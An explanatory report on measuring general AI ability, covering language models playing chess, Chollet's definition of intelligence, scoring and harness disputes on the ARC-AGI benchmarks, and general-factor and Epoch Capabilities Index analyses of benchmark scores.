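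The jump from 27.6% to 64.9% between two versions of one model suggests that improvements made for other purposes can carry over to robots. But a simulation leaves out worn joints, slippery objects and much else, and a video of a few successes doesn't give a failure rate. Shanghai AI Laboratory's book-length survey *Physical AI* (October 2026) gives particular attention to the move from simulation to real machines and to reliability over long periods.

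### Chess, from Deep Blue to language models

Chess allows a comparison across the whole period since 1997. Dedicated programs have improved steadily since Deep Blue, and Stockfish has a rating above 3500 on the lists that rank chess programs. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 is the highest any person has achieved. The two scales don't match exactly, but no grandmaster would expect to win a match against Stockfish.

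In August 2025 Kaggle, a Google company that runs data-science contests, held a chess tournament for eight general-purpose models. The rules barred the models from using a chess program, and a model that repeatedly proposed illegal moves lost the game. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, went out in the first round for this reason. OpenAI's o3 won the final 4–0 against Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Carlsen, who was commentating, guessed that o3 played at a rating of about 1200 and Grok 4 at about 800.

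Ratings predict results with the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400)).

If Carlsen's guess is right, o3 would on average score about 1 point in 16,000 games against him. The formula isn't reliable at such extremes, but o3 is clearly far weaker than Carlsen. Deep Blue, which could do only a small fraction of what o3 can, had beaten a world champion 28 years earlier.

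Language models have to keep track of the chessboard through text, so one mistake can lead to an illegal move. They also look ahead by writing out possible moves token by token, which is far slower than Deep Blue's search.

A transformer can play chess extremely well if its developers devote its training to the game, so the type of network isn't the main obstacle. In 2024 Google DeepMind researchers trained a fairly small transformer on 10 million chess games, with Stockfish's evaluations as the right answers. It reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast online games without looking ahead at all. A generalist model's training contains relatively little chess. The models of late 2026 reason much better than o3, so they probably play better too, but they would have to gain more than 2,000 rating points to catch Stockfish.

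Outside a tournament, a general-purpose model with a code tool can run Stockfish, a specialist chess program. The combined system plays better than any person, but its skill at choosing moves comes from Stockfish.

### Where specialists still lead

Biologists use general-purpose models in much the same way. AlphaFold and its successors were built specifically to predict protein shapes, and learned to do so from a large archive of laboratory measurements. General-purpose language models haven't replaced these programs, but have learned to operate them and others like them. In Anthropic's tests in June 2026, Mythos 5 chose where on a protein a drug might attach, ran specialised design programs and fixed the errors that came up. It produced strong candidates for 9 of 14 target proteins, and matched or beat experienced human operators in one test. The human operators used similar tools, so the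 comparison doesn't show that Mythos 5 could predict a protein's shape without such tools.

Mythos 5.2, a general-purpose model, did some of the work of researchers who design specialist tools when it developed a new method for predicting the structure of a virus shell used to deliver gene therapies. According to Anthropic, the method accurately modelled 28 of the 34 shells it was applied to.

Weather forecasting is similar to protein prediction. Specialist networks trained on decades of weather records produce a global forecast in minutes, as millions of numbers on a grid. A language model would be a slow and expensive way to produce those numbers, even if it could match the specialist networks' accuracy. Specialist networks have kept their clearest lead on problems like these, where the input and output have a fixed form, a large archive of measurements exists, and users repeat the same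 calculation many times.

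## 2019 to 2026: testing whether a system can learn unfamiliar tasks

In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that AI researchers should measure how well a system copes with tasks nobody had prepared it for, which a long list of skills doesn't show. He published a set of visual puzzles to test this. AI systems took about five years to make much progress on these puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, they made rapid progress in less than six months. The best general-purpose model scored 0.5% in March 2026, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on whether it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

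### How developers can buy skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that a high score on a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise the score by building in knowledge of the task, as Deep Blue's team did with its chess patterns, or by supplying more training data. He imagined a program that stores situations from a video game together with the right action for each. In a new situation, it copies the action from the most similar stored one. With enough examples, this program could play almost any video game well just by looking up near matches.

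OpenAI Five, which played the team combat game *Dota 2*, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top players. But within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to win. It also could play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in programs. A person who plays chess well must have learned to, using abilities that would also help with other tasks. A program may reach the same standard using methods that are useless for anything else. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

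### Priors, experience and generalisation difficulty

The definition uses three quantities. Like Legg and Hutter's measure, it expresses them through the length of the shortest program that does a job.

- **Priors** are what the system already knows about a task before it starts to learn it.
- **Experience** is the new and relevant information it receives while learning. If a fast learner has understood a task after ten examples, the next 90 don't count. They do count for a slow learner that still needs them.
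- **Generalisation difficulty** is how much the simplest rule that fits the practice material would have to change to work in the test.

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. Suppose a system is trained on two points, −0.75, labelled "false", and 0.15, labelled "true". One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if above zero". The test point is −0.1, which is also "true", so the rule fails. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one labels −0.1 correctly. If the simplest rule had passed the test, the difficulty would have been zero, and the system would have received no credit for learning the task.

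Leaving out an average over the different ways a system might be taught, the formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × difficulty / (priors + experience)].

In an invented example, two systems start with priors of 0.1 and reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.6. The fast learner needs experience of 0.2, so its fraction is 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2), or 2. The slow learner needs experience of 1.1, so its fraction is 0.6/(0.1 + 1.1), or 0.5.

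"Value" is how much the evaluator cares about a task. Chollet gives weight only to tasks that matter to people, because he thinks a single scale for all possible tasks is a mistake. As with Legg and Hutter's measure, nobody can calculate the formula exactly.

Under Chollet's definition, a system that already knew how to do everything would score badly because it would have nothing left to learn, yet most users would be delighted with it. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, questions whether intelligence reduces to efficient learning but accepts such learning as one sign of it. That seems about right, and Chollet did not claim to have found the one true definition. His formula measures how well a system learns new tasks, which is different from the range of tasks it can do.

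### A worked puzzle

Each puzzle in Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows about three pairs of coloured grids, each with an input and its output. The grids use up to ten colours and measure at most 30 by 30 cells. The solver has to work out the rule that connects the pairs, then draw the output for a new input, cell by cell. The original version allowed three tries, and every cell had to be correct. In one puzzle a diagonal line bounces off a red obstacle, and in another the answer is the shape that appears most often.

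This invented example is much smaller than a real puzzle. R is a red cell, B is a blue cell and a dot is an empty one.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | R . . B . | . . R B . |
| Example 2 | R . . . B | . . . R B |
| Test | B . . . R | ? |

The rule "red moves two cells to the right" fits Example 1, but in Example 2 red moves three. "Red slides right until something stops it" fits both. But in the test, red is already at the right-hand edge, so under that rule it would not move. Most people would see red as moving *towards* blue and answer "B R . . .". The solver has to prefer a rule about two objects to a simpler rule about a direction, and generalisation difficulty is supposed to measure this kind of step.

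The puzzles contain no words or familiar pictures. They rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, roughly what infants understand about objects, goals, small numbers and shapes. Chollet wrote 1,000 puzzles, each with its own rule, and kept 200 private so developers could not prepare for them. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every one.

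### Scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying huge numbers of short programs built from hand-written parts. Making language models bigger barely helped. Progress came in 2024 from systems that used more computation on each puzzle. Some competition entries used test-time training, adjusting a network's weights on the puzzle's own examples before answering. OpenAI's o3 instead reasoned at length in text. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded to run the benchmark, considers this the first time language models showed any real ability to handle novelty. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), adds that models without such reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

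ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the grids but combined several rules in one puzzle. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the originals. The organisers tested more than 400 members of the public and kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved. The claim that humans solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 therefore describes the group's combined results. AI Engineer notes in its account of a conference talk that not every participant solved every puzzle.

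| Benchmark | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Competition winner | About 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Best competition entries | 53.5% to 55.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | OpenAI o3 (preview) | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing |
| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |

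*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, gives the higher figure for the 2024 competition. The scores for Opus 5 come from *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* in The Decoder.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

In 2019, Chollet listed ARC's lack of interaction as a weakness. Real problem-solvers try things and see what happens, but an ARC puzzle gives the solver all the evidence at the start. ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, is interactive and consists of 135 small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player has up to five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell, and must work out without instructions what the keys do and how to win. Each game's first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

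ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public to play candidate games in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the designers considered a game for inclusion only if at least two finished every level on their first encounter. Here too, "humans can solve 100%" means that some people finished each game, not that a typical player could finish them all.

The score depends on how many actions a system takes. For each level it completes,

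level score = (human actions / system's actions)².

The human figure is the middle action count among people who finished the level, or the higher of the two middle counts if an even number finished. ARC Prize squared the ratio of human to system actions so that blind trial and error would earn very little. If people need 10 actions and the system needs 20, the system gets 25%. A system that beats the human figure can earn slightly more than 100% on a level, but no more than 100% on a whole game.

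Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the levels have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, out of a total of 15. Suppose people need 10 actions on every level, and a system finishes the first three in 10, 20 and 40 actions before getting stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, so its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / 15, or about 11%.

If the number of actions didn't matter, the same performance would earn 40%.

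Models that scored below 1% at launch were rarely getting past levels that even random play can sometimes solve. The squared ratio can't explain scores this low. ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times as many actions as a human, so any level it finishes should earn at least about 4%. Finishing only the first level of every five-level game at human speed would give a total of 6.7%.

Counting actions comes close to measuring Chollet's "experience", since each action reveals something about the game. But *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that internal computation isn't counted, so a model can reason for any length of time before each move without penalty. The score also doesn't include priors. The designers tried to equalise them by avoiding language, cultural symbols and resemblance to existing games, but this works only if nobody trains a model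 on similar games.

### From 0.5% to 62.7%

These scores all come from ARC Prize's standard setup. They cover the 55 "semi-private" games, which ARC Prize keeps hidden but has to send to the developers' servers during a test.

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| By July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
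| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

ARC Prize revised its scoring rules in April, so the launch figures differ between sources. The Decoder's March article *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives Opus 4.6 only 0.25%, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.37%. These differences hardly affect the trend. When GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called the score scandalously bad by human standards but scandalously good compared with other models. He added that the benchmark would be saturated by the end of the year if the charted trend continued.

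### The dispute over the harness

Researchers at Duke University built a harness around Opus 4.6 after studying a few of ARC Prize's public games. It raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0% on another game. Much of the intelligence in the successful run had come from the researchers, so ARC Prize gave every model the same short prompt and no tools in its official tests.

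That setup also left models with very little memory. A model receives a separate request for each turn, and before it answers, it may reason at length in text that the user never sees. The standard harness passes on only the notes the model writes in its visible reply. If a model works out on turn 12 that touching a yellow block rotates the walls, but replies only "move left", it has to work that out again on turn 13.

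OpenAI objected to this in July 2026. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning between turns and compacted older material when the record grew too long. With these settings the model scored 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Comparing that score with the official 7.8% probably exaggerates the effect, because OpenAI measured its improvement on the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones. Chollet replied that harnesses built for the benchmark were still not allowed, but that general settings available to every customer were fair if developers reported them along with the cost.

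By Astra's release in September, ARC Prize was publishing both kinds of result. Its "Provider Adapter" harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores at six levels of reasoning effort. Four of them appear here, with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
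|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,000 | 98.6% | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | $41,000 | 99.9% | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,000 | 98.0% | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | $50,000 | 96.7% | $23,000 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasises the result in the bottom row, where Astra, with the adapter and no extra reasoning effort, beat its best result in the standard harness by 34 points. TNW also corrected its earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which it had helped to spread. Those scores come from different harnesses, and the fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%.

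The argument for using the 62.7% score is that every developer's model is tested under the same conditions. ARC Prize also thinks that a future AGI ought to manage with only the notes it chooses to keep. The argument for using the 99.9% score is that the people tested could remember their reasoning from one action to the next. The adapter also contains no knowledge of the games and is closer to how customers can use the model.

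The adapter score seems the better guide to whether Astra can learn these games. TNW's headline goes too far, because memory alone wasn't enough. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two aids and reached only 38.3%, so most of the remaining difference must come from Astra's weights. The standard score is still more useful for ranking models from different companies.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than models even after models could finish the games. The comparison may slightly overstate Astra's advantage, because the human participants earned $5 for each game they finished within a limited session. This gave them more reason to save time than to save actions, whereas a model faces no penalty for thinking longer.

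### Whether practice defeats the test

If developers can use data to make a system skilled at chess, they may be able to do the same for ARC puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this could work. A developer asks a model to invent new puzzles, has it solve them, checks the answers automatically and trains the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of puzzles, few of the hidden test puzzles will be truly unfamiliar to the model. NVARC scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 with a small model trained partly on artificial puzzles in this way.

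ARC Prize believes that similar practice, deliberate or not, inflated the leading models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Its evidence is a passage in the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The puzzles are given to a model as grids of numbers, and the prompt mentions neither ARC nor colours. Gemini's reasoning nevertheless referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours the benchmark uses. This shows that the model had learned the format well, but it could have done so from the public puzzles, which are all over the web and will be in any large model's training data. The passage therefore doesn't show how much practice raised the score.

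Guanghan Ning's Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games, is a better test for Claude Opus 5, the first Claude model that Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, roughly level with two other models, and improved on Opus 4.8 by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though he can't tell from his test what data Anthropic used.

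In Chollet's terms, such practice adds to a model's priors and makes the games less difficult, so the same score indicates less intelligence. Keeping the games hidden prevents a model from memorising them, but outsiders can't see how many similar games a developer used in training. Astra's 99.9% is therefore strong evidence that it can learn games of this kind from very few actions, but weaker evidence that it could learn quite different tasks as efficiently.

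### What the costs add

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost, on the view that intelligence includes solving problems efficiently. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. The human players received about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 if they finished it. Astra needed about half as many actions as people did but cost roughly 19 times as much, so whether it learned more efficiently depends on whether one counts actions or money. The ratio reflects 2026 prices more than any lasting difference, because the price of a model's work tends to fall quickly and payments to volunteers mostly cover their time.

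In the standard harness, Astra cost about half as much to run at maximum effort as with no extra effort. Presumably a model that works out a game early needs fewer turns, which saves more than the additional reasoning costs.

### Why a full score does not establish AGI

Chollet and ARC Prize define AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, and as efficiently. ARC Prize said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI, and repeated this after Astra's result. In the benchmark's games, unlike in most jobs, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a fixed way to win.

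Nobody has established how well ARC scores predict performance on other tasks, a weakness Chollet acknowledged in 2019. He speculated then that a system with human-level results on ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a handful of demonstrations, though he warned that this might be wrong if the puzzles had shortcuts. By July 2026 the best models had nearly perfect scores on ARC-AGI-1, but the best system tested on the Remote Labor Index still failed at more than five in six freelance projects. This counts against his prediction, although some projects failed for reasons unrelated to learning, such as trouble with design software.

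ARC Prize intends to keep replacing its tests as models get better at them. Mike Knoop, its other co-founder, spoke in March 2026 of yearly versions up to ARC-AGI-5, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026). In September the organisation was still deciding what the next test should measure, and named two candidates, whether an AI system can improve itself and whether it can innovate when nobody has set a goal. Both would be much harder to score than a game, because they have no fixed way to win and no obvious human move count to compare against.

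## 2023 to 2026: whether abilities rise together

Language models that do better on one benchmark usually do better on others, although a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-1 did not mean that a model could finish a freelance project. Between 2023 and 2026, several researchers studied this pattern with statistics that psychologists had developed for human intelligence tests. In most of their samples, a single number per model accounted for about two thirds or more of the differences in scores. This number helps predict how models will rank on a similar test, but it doesn't measure how many kinds of task a model can do.

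### The idea borrowed from human testing

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. Correlation measures this on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means two sets of scores rise together perfectly and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50. One general factor, called g, typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in scores.

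Spearman thought that g was a real mental ability. Another psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, replied in 1916 that every test draws on many small skills, and that scores rise together because the tests share some of them. Both accounts fit the same correlations, so finding a general factor in people or in language models doesn't settle what causes it.

### Computing a first principal component

The simplest way to find a general factor is to compute the first principal component of a table of scores. This invented table has five models and three benchmarks.

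| Model | Maths | Coding | Law | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 45% | 40% | −2.05 |
| B | 40% | 40% | 50% | −1.63 |
| C | 50% | 50% | 60% | 0 |
| D | 60% | 55% | 80% | 1.63 |
| E | 70% | 60% | 70% | 2.05 |

The first step is to put the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting each benchmark's average from its scores and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary. Model A's scores of 30% in maths and 40% in law both become −1.41.

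The second step is to find the weighted sum of the three standardised scores that spreads the models out as far as possible. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always increase the spread. Here the best weights are 0.59 for maths and 0.57 each for coding and law. Model A gets 0.59 × (−1.41) + 0.57 × (−0.71) + 0.57 × (−1.41), or about −2.05.

The variance of a set of numbers is the average squared distance from their mean. Each standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, so the table has a total variance of 3. The first component has a variance of 2.73, which is 91% of the total, so it "explains 91% of the variance". Someone who knew only the last column could reconstruct the standardised scores fairly well, with 9% of the variance left over. The figure doesn't measure how many questions the models got right, and would still be 91% if every model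 scored 20 points lower on every benchmark.

The percentage also depends on the number of benchmarks. If every pair has the same correlation r, the first of K components explains

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K.

If every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.7, the first principal component explains 77.5% of the variance across four benchmarks and 72.5% across twelve. With four unrelated benchmarks, it would still explain 25%, even with an unlimited number of models. Percentages from studies with different numbers of benchmarks are therefore only roughly comparable.

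### Three factors in 29 models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, made an early attempt to apply these methods to language models. They took the published scores of 29 models on 27 tasks, including summarising news articles, solving mathematics problems and predicting the next word. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They used factor analysis, a relative of principal components that looks for hidden abilities behind the scores, and found that three factors fitted better than one:

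- Comprehension explained 33% of the variance.
- Language modelling, or predicting text, explained 31%.
- Reasoning explained 17%.

The three factors did not always rise together. Larger models did better on all of them, but instruction-tuned models tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text. This makes sense because instruction tuning trains a model to give useful answers rather than likely continuations.

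Twenty-nine models is a small sample for 27 tasks. The three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, although a second statistical method gave much the same grouping. The reasoning factor depends heavily on two versions of one OpenAI model, which scored 3.6 and 3.1 on it, while no other model scored above 1.1. The factors' names are also a matter of judgement. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that the "comprehension" factor includes tasks that the researchers had themselves labelled as domain knowledge, commonsense reasoning or deductive reasoning.

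### One factor in 591 models

Ilić and Gignac studied a far larger sample of 591 models. They started with 3,862 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates. Their 12 tests covered reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge.

Every pair of tests had a positive correlation, and the average was 0.73, well above the human figure. Ilić and Gignac had expected four separate abilities beneath the general one, but that model didn't work, so they settled on one with a general factor behind all 12 tests and a weaker second factor for knowledge and reading. The general factor explained 66% of the variance. Language models with more weights tended to score higher on it (a correlation of 0.54), though the gains were steepest up to about 10 billion weights.

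The factor may look stronger than the human one partly because the tests were so alike. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, and none tested spatial ability, which a full human test battery would include. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge this, but note that even the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate with each other at only 0.55 to 0.60. They also suggest that models' scores contain less random error, since a model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. They call the result "artificial general ability" rather than AGI, and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or only learned expertise.

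*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found the same broad pattern across 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks, with one factor explaining 75% of the variance. The paper treats this as a weakness of the benchmarks, because ten tests that largely measure the same thing provide less information than they appear to.

### Whether the general factor has weakened

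Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, asked whether the factor changes over time. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Only 42% of the model-benchmark pairs had scores, because old models had never been tested on the newer benchmarks and new models were often not tested on the older ones. He therefore used smaller sets of benchmarks for which enough models had scores on every benchmark in the set.

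The first component explained 90% of the variance across 19 models with scores on all five of his core benchmarks. He then divided the models by release date and repeated the calculation on four benchmarks: MMLU, two sets of mathematics problems and a programming test.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
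| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that in 2023 all the laboratories were training larger models on more text, so all abilities improved together. Later they began to specialise, and reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek's R1 outperformed other models on hard problems without a matching gain in general knowledge.

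The 64% is the least reliable figure because it comes from only four models. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models at random, the first component still explained 64% or more about one time in 20. With four models, unrelated scores would give roughly 60% on average. The last row is therefore not evidence of a weaker general factor, or of any general factor. Krakauer also says that the data for this period are too few to test.

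The earlier decline has somewhat better support. On the five core benchmarks, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the second and third periods, with seven models in each. However, the average score also rose, from 59% to 80%. As models approach full marks, their scores differ less and chance errors account for more of the remaining differences, which lowers the correlations even if no model has specialised. When Krakauer pooled models from all periods on the four benchmarks, the share stayed above 90%.

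Krakauer also concluded that models gain in one ability at the expense of another, because most of the correlations that remained after he removed the general factor (the first component) were negative. Those correlations don't justify the conclusion. The component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so what is left of each model's scores has to add up to about zero, and a model left with a positive score on one benchmark must have negative scores on others. This alone would produce an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer's was −0.24.

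### Why scores might rise together anyway

Krakauer lists three ways a collection of language models differs from a sample of people, and each could produce a general factor even if the models had no general ability.

Later models are better at almost everything, so a table that mixes models from 2019 and 2025 will show high correlations between abilities, just as a table of children aged 5 to 15 would show one between height and vocabulary. Krakauer checked this by predicting each model's scores from its release date and analysing only the differences from those predictions. The first component then explained 77% of the variance instead of 90%, so steady improvement over time accounts for some of the factor but far from all of it.

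The models also share much of their training data. If two tests draw on the same parts of the web, a model that has learned more from those parts will do better on both. Many of the 591 models in the larger study were adapted versions of others, so they were not all independent cases.

Laboratories try to do well on the standard benchmarks. A laboratory with more money and staff can prepare its model for mathematics, programming and science tests at once, which will raise its scores on all of them. Controlling for release date doesn't remove this effect, because laboratories differ in resources at any given time. None of the four studies of a general factor can separate such preparation from a more general improvement.

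### What a correlation shows about breadth

A general factor describes differences between systems, not the range of tasks any one system can do. If someone tested 100 old pocket calculators, some with failing batteries, on addition, subtraction and multiplication, the calculators that failed at one operation would mostly fail at the others. A single factor would explain nearly all the variance in their scores, even though none of them could do more than arithmetic.

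Systems can also be broadly capable without a general factor. If 100 systems could each do every office job well, with small and unrelated differences in skill, the correlations between their scores on different jobs would be close to zero and there would be no general factor. If every language model failed a shoelace-tying test, adding that test would not change the general factor either, because scores that don't vary can't correlate with anything.

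A strong general factor makes it possible to predict roughly how a new model will do on one benchmark from its results on similar ones. But the prediction holds only for the kinds of tests and models in the sample, and nearly all of those tests were text questions.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (41, according to its *Overview*) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A plain average wouldn't work, because models have taken different tests, and 60% on an easy test shows less ability than 60% on a hard one.

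The index instead uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability of 130 should score about 12%, one at 140 should score 50%, and one at 150 should score 88%. Nobody knows the difficulties, slopes or capabilities in advance, so a computer searches for the set of values that best fits all the recorded scores. As Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, models count as more capable if they do well on difficult benchmarks, and benchmarks count as more difficult if capable models do badly on them. This circularity is harmless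 because many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks. These overlaps also let Epoch compare two models that have no benchmark in common.

The ECI scale has no natural zero, and Epoch AI sets GPT-5 at 150. *Interpreting ECI* lists GPT-5 mini at about 142, with scores of 78% on practice questions for the AIME mathematics contest and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath.

A single scale makes it easy to measure how far apart models are. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used one to check whether academic studies test up-to-date models. In the median paper of 12,668, the models were about 10 points behind the best one available at the time of testing. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 8 points apart. The gap was 3.5 points among the 746 papers that stated when they ran their tests, so the 10-point figure depends partly on estimated dates.

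### Why a capable specialist can score low

The ECI describes each model with a single number. This is roughly adequate for ordinary language models on ordinary benchmarks, but it fails for a system with one outstanding ability. For example, if five hypothetical benchmarks, one in mathematics and four in other subjects, all have a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, the best-fitting capability is the one that predicts the model's average score.

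| System | Maths | Each of the other four | Average | Capability from all five | Capability from maths alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 95% | 10% | 27% | 135 | 155 |
| Generalist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 140 | 140 |

The specialist is far better at mathematics but has the lower index. If four of the five benchmarks had been in mathematics, it would have come out well ahead, so the choice of tests again determines what counts as general. Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for fields such as mathematics and software. According to *Domain-specific ECI*, these keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope and recalculate only the models' capabilities, much as in the last column. A program such as AlphaFold couldn't take most of the tests.

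The index also depends on which models Epoch has tested. Costa cites simulations in which such methods gave unstable results when the models were few or closely related, and argues that no single number can replace a set of different measures.

### Rating what each question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wanted a measure of ability that wouldn't change whenever someone added another model. They started with the questions. They wrote 18 rubrics, or marking guides, each of which rates one demand from 0 (none) to 5 or more:

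- Eleven rubrics cover mental skills, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding what other people believe.
- Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences.
- Two cover other sources of difficulty, namely how unusual a question is and how long it takes to work through.

For example, one well-known puzzle is to predict where a girl will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

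GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people. Zhou and colleagues then gave all the questions to 15 language models and plotted each model's success against the level of each demand. To isolate each demand, they counted a question at a given level only if none of its other demands was higher.

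A model's success rate usually falls as questions become more demanding, and its ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, similar to METR's time horizon. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences and correctly answered 62% of the questions used for that estimate. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower its average below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3. Its ability also wouldn't change if a stronger model were added to the study, whereas a factor score or an ECI value can.

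The estimates are less reliable at the top of the scale. The strongest models still answered many level-5 questions correctly, so some of their abilities were estimated at above 5. Those estimates depend partly on the fitted curve, which assumes that every model fails completely at level 20.

The 15 profiles show in more detail whether abilities rise together. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Reasoning models, including some small ones, were clearly better at logic, quantitative reasoning and picking out relevant information. They also did better at understanding other minds, though only about 300 questions tested this. The profiles support Krakauer's idea that reasoning training improves some abilities more than others, and they are stronger evidence for it than his four-model figure.

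### Predicting success on unseen tasks

A model's ability profile should help predict which questions it will get right. A model with level 2 ability in logic will probably fail a question that demands level 4, however much it knows. For their main predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each model. The program learned from the model's past results to estimate its chance of answering a question correctly, based on the question's 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess.

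They measured accuracy with a statistic called AUROC. Pick one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong. AUROC is the probability that the program gave the first a higher chance of success. Guessing at random gives 0.5 and perfect predictions give 1. The averages across the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones, were:

| Questions to predict | AUROC |
|---|---|
| New questions from tasks used in training | 0.84 |
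| Questions from tasks left out of training | 0.81 |
| Questions from whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 |

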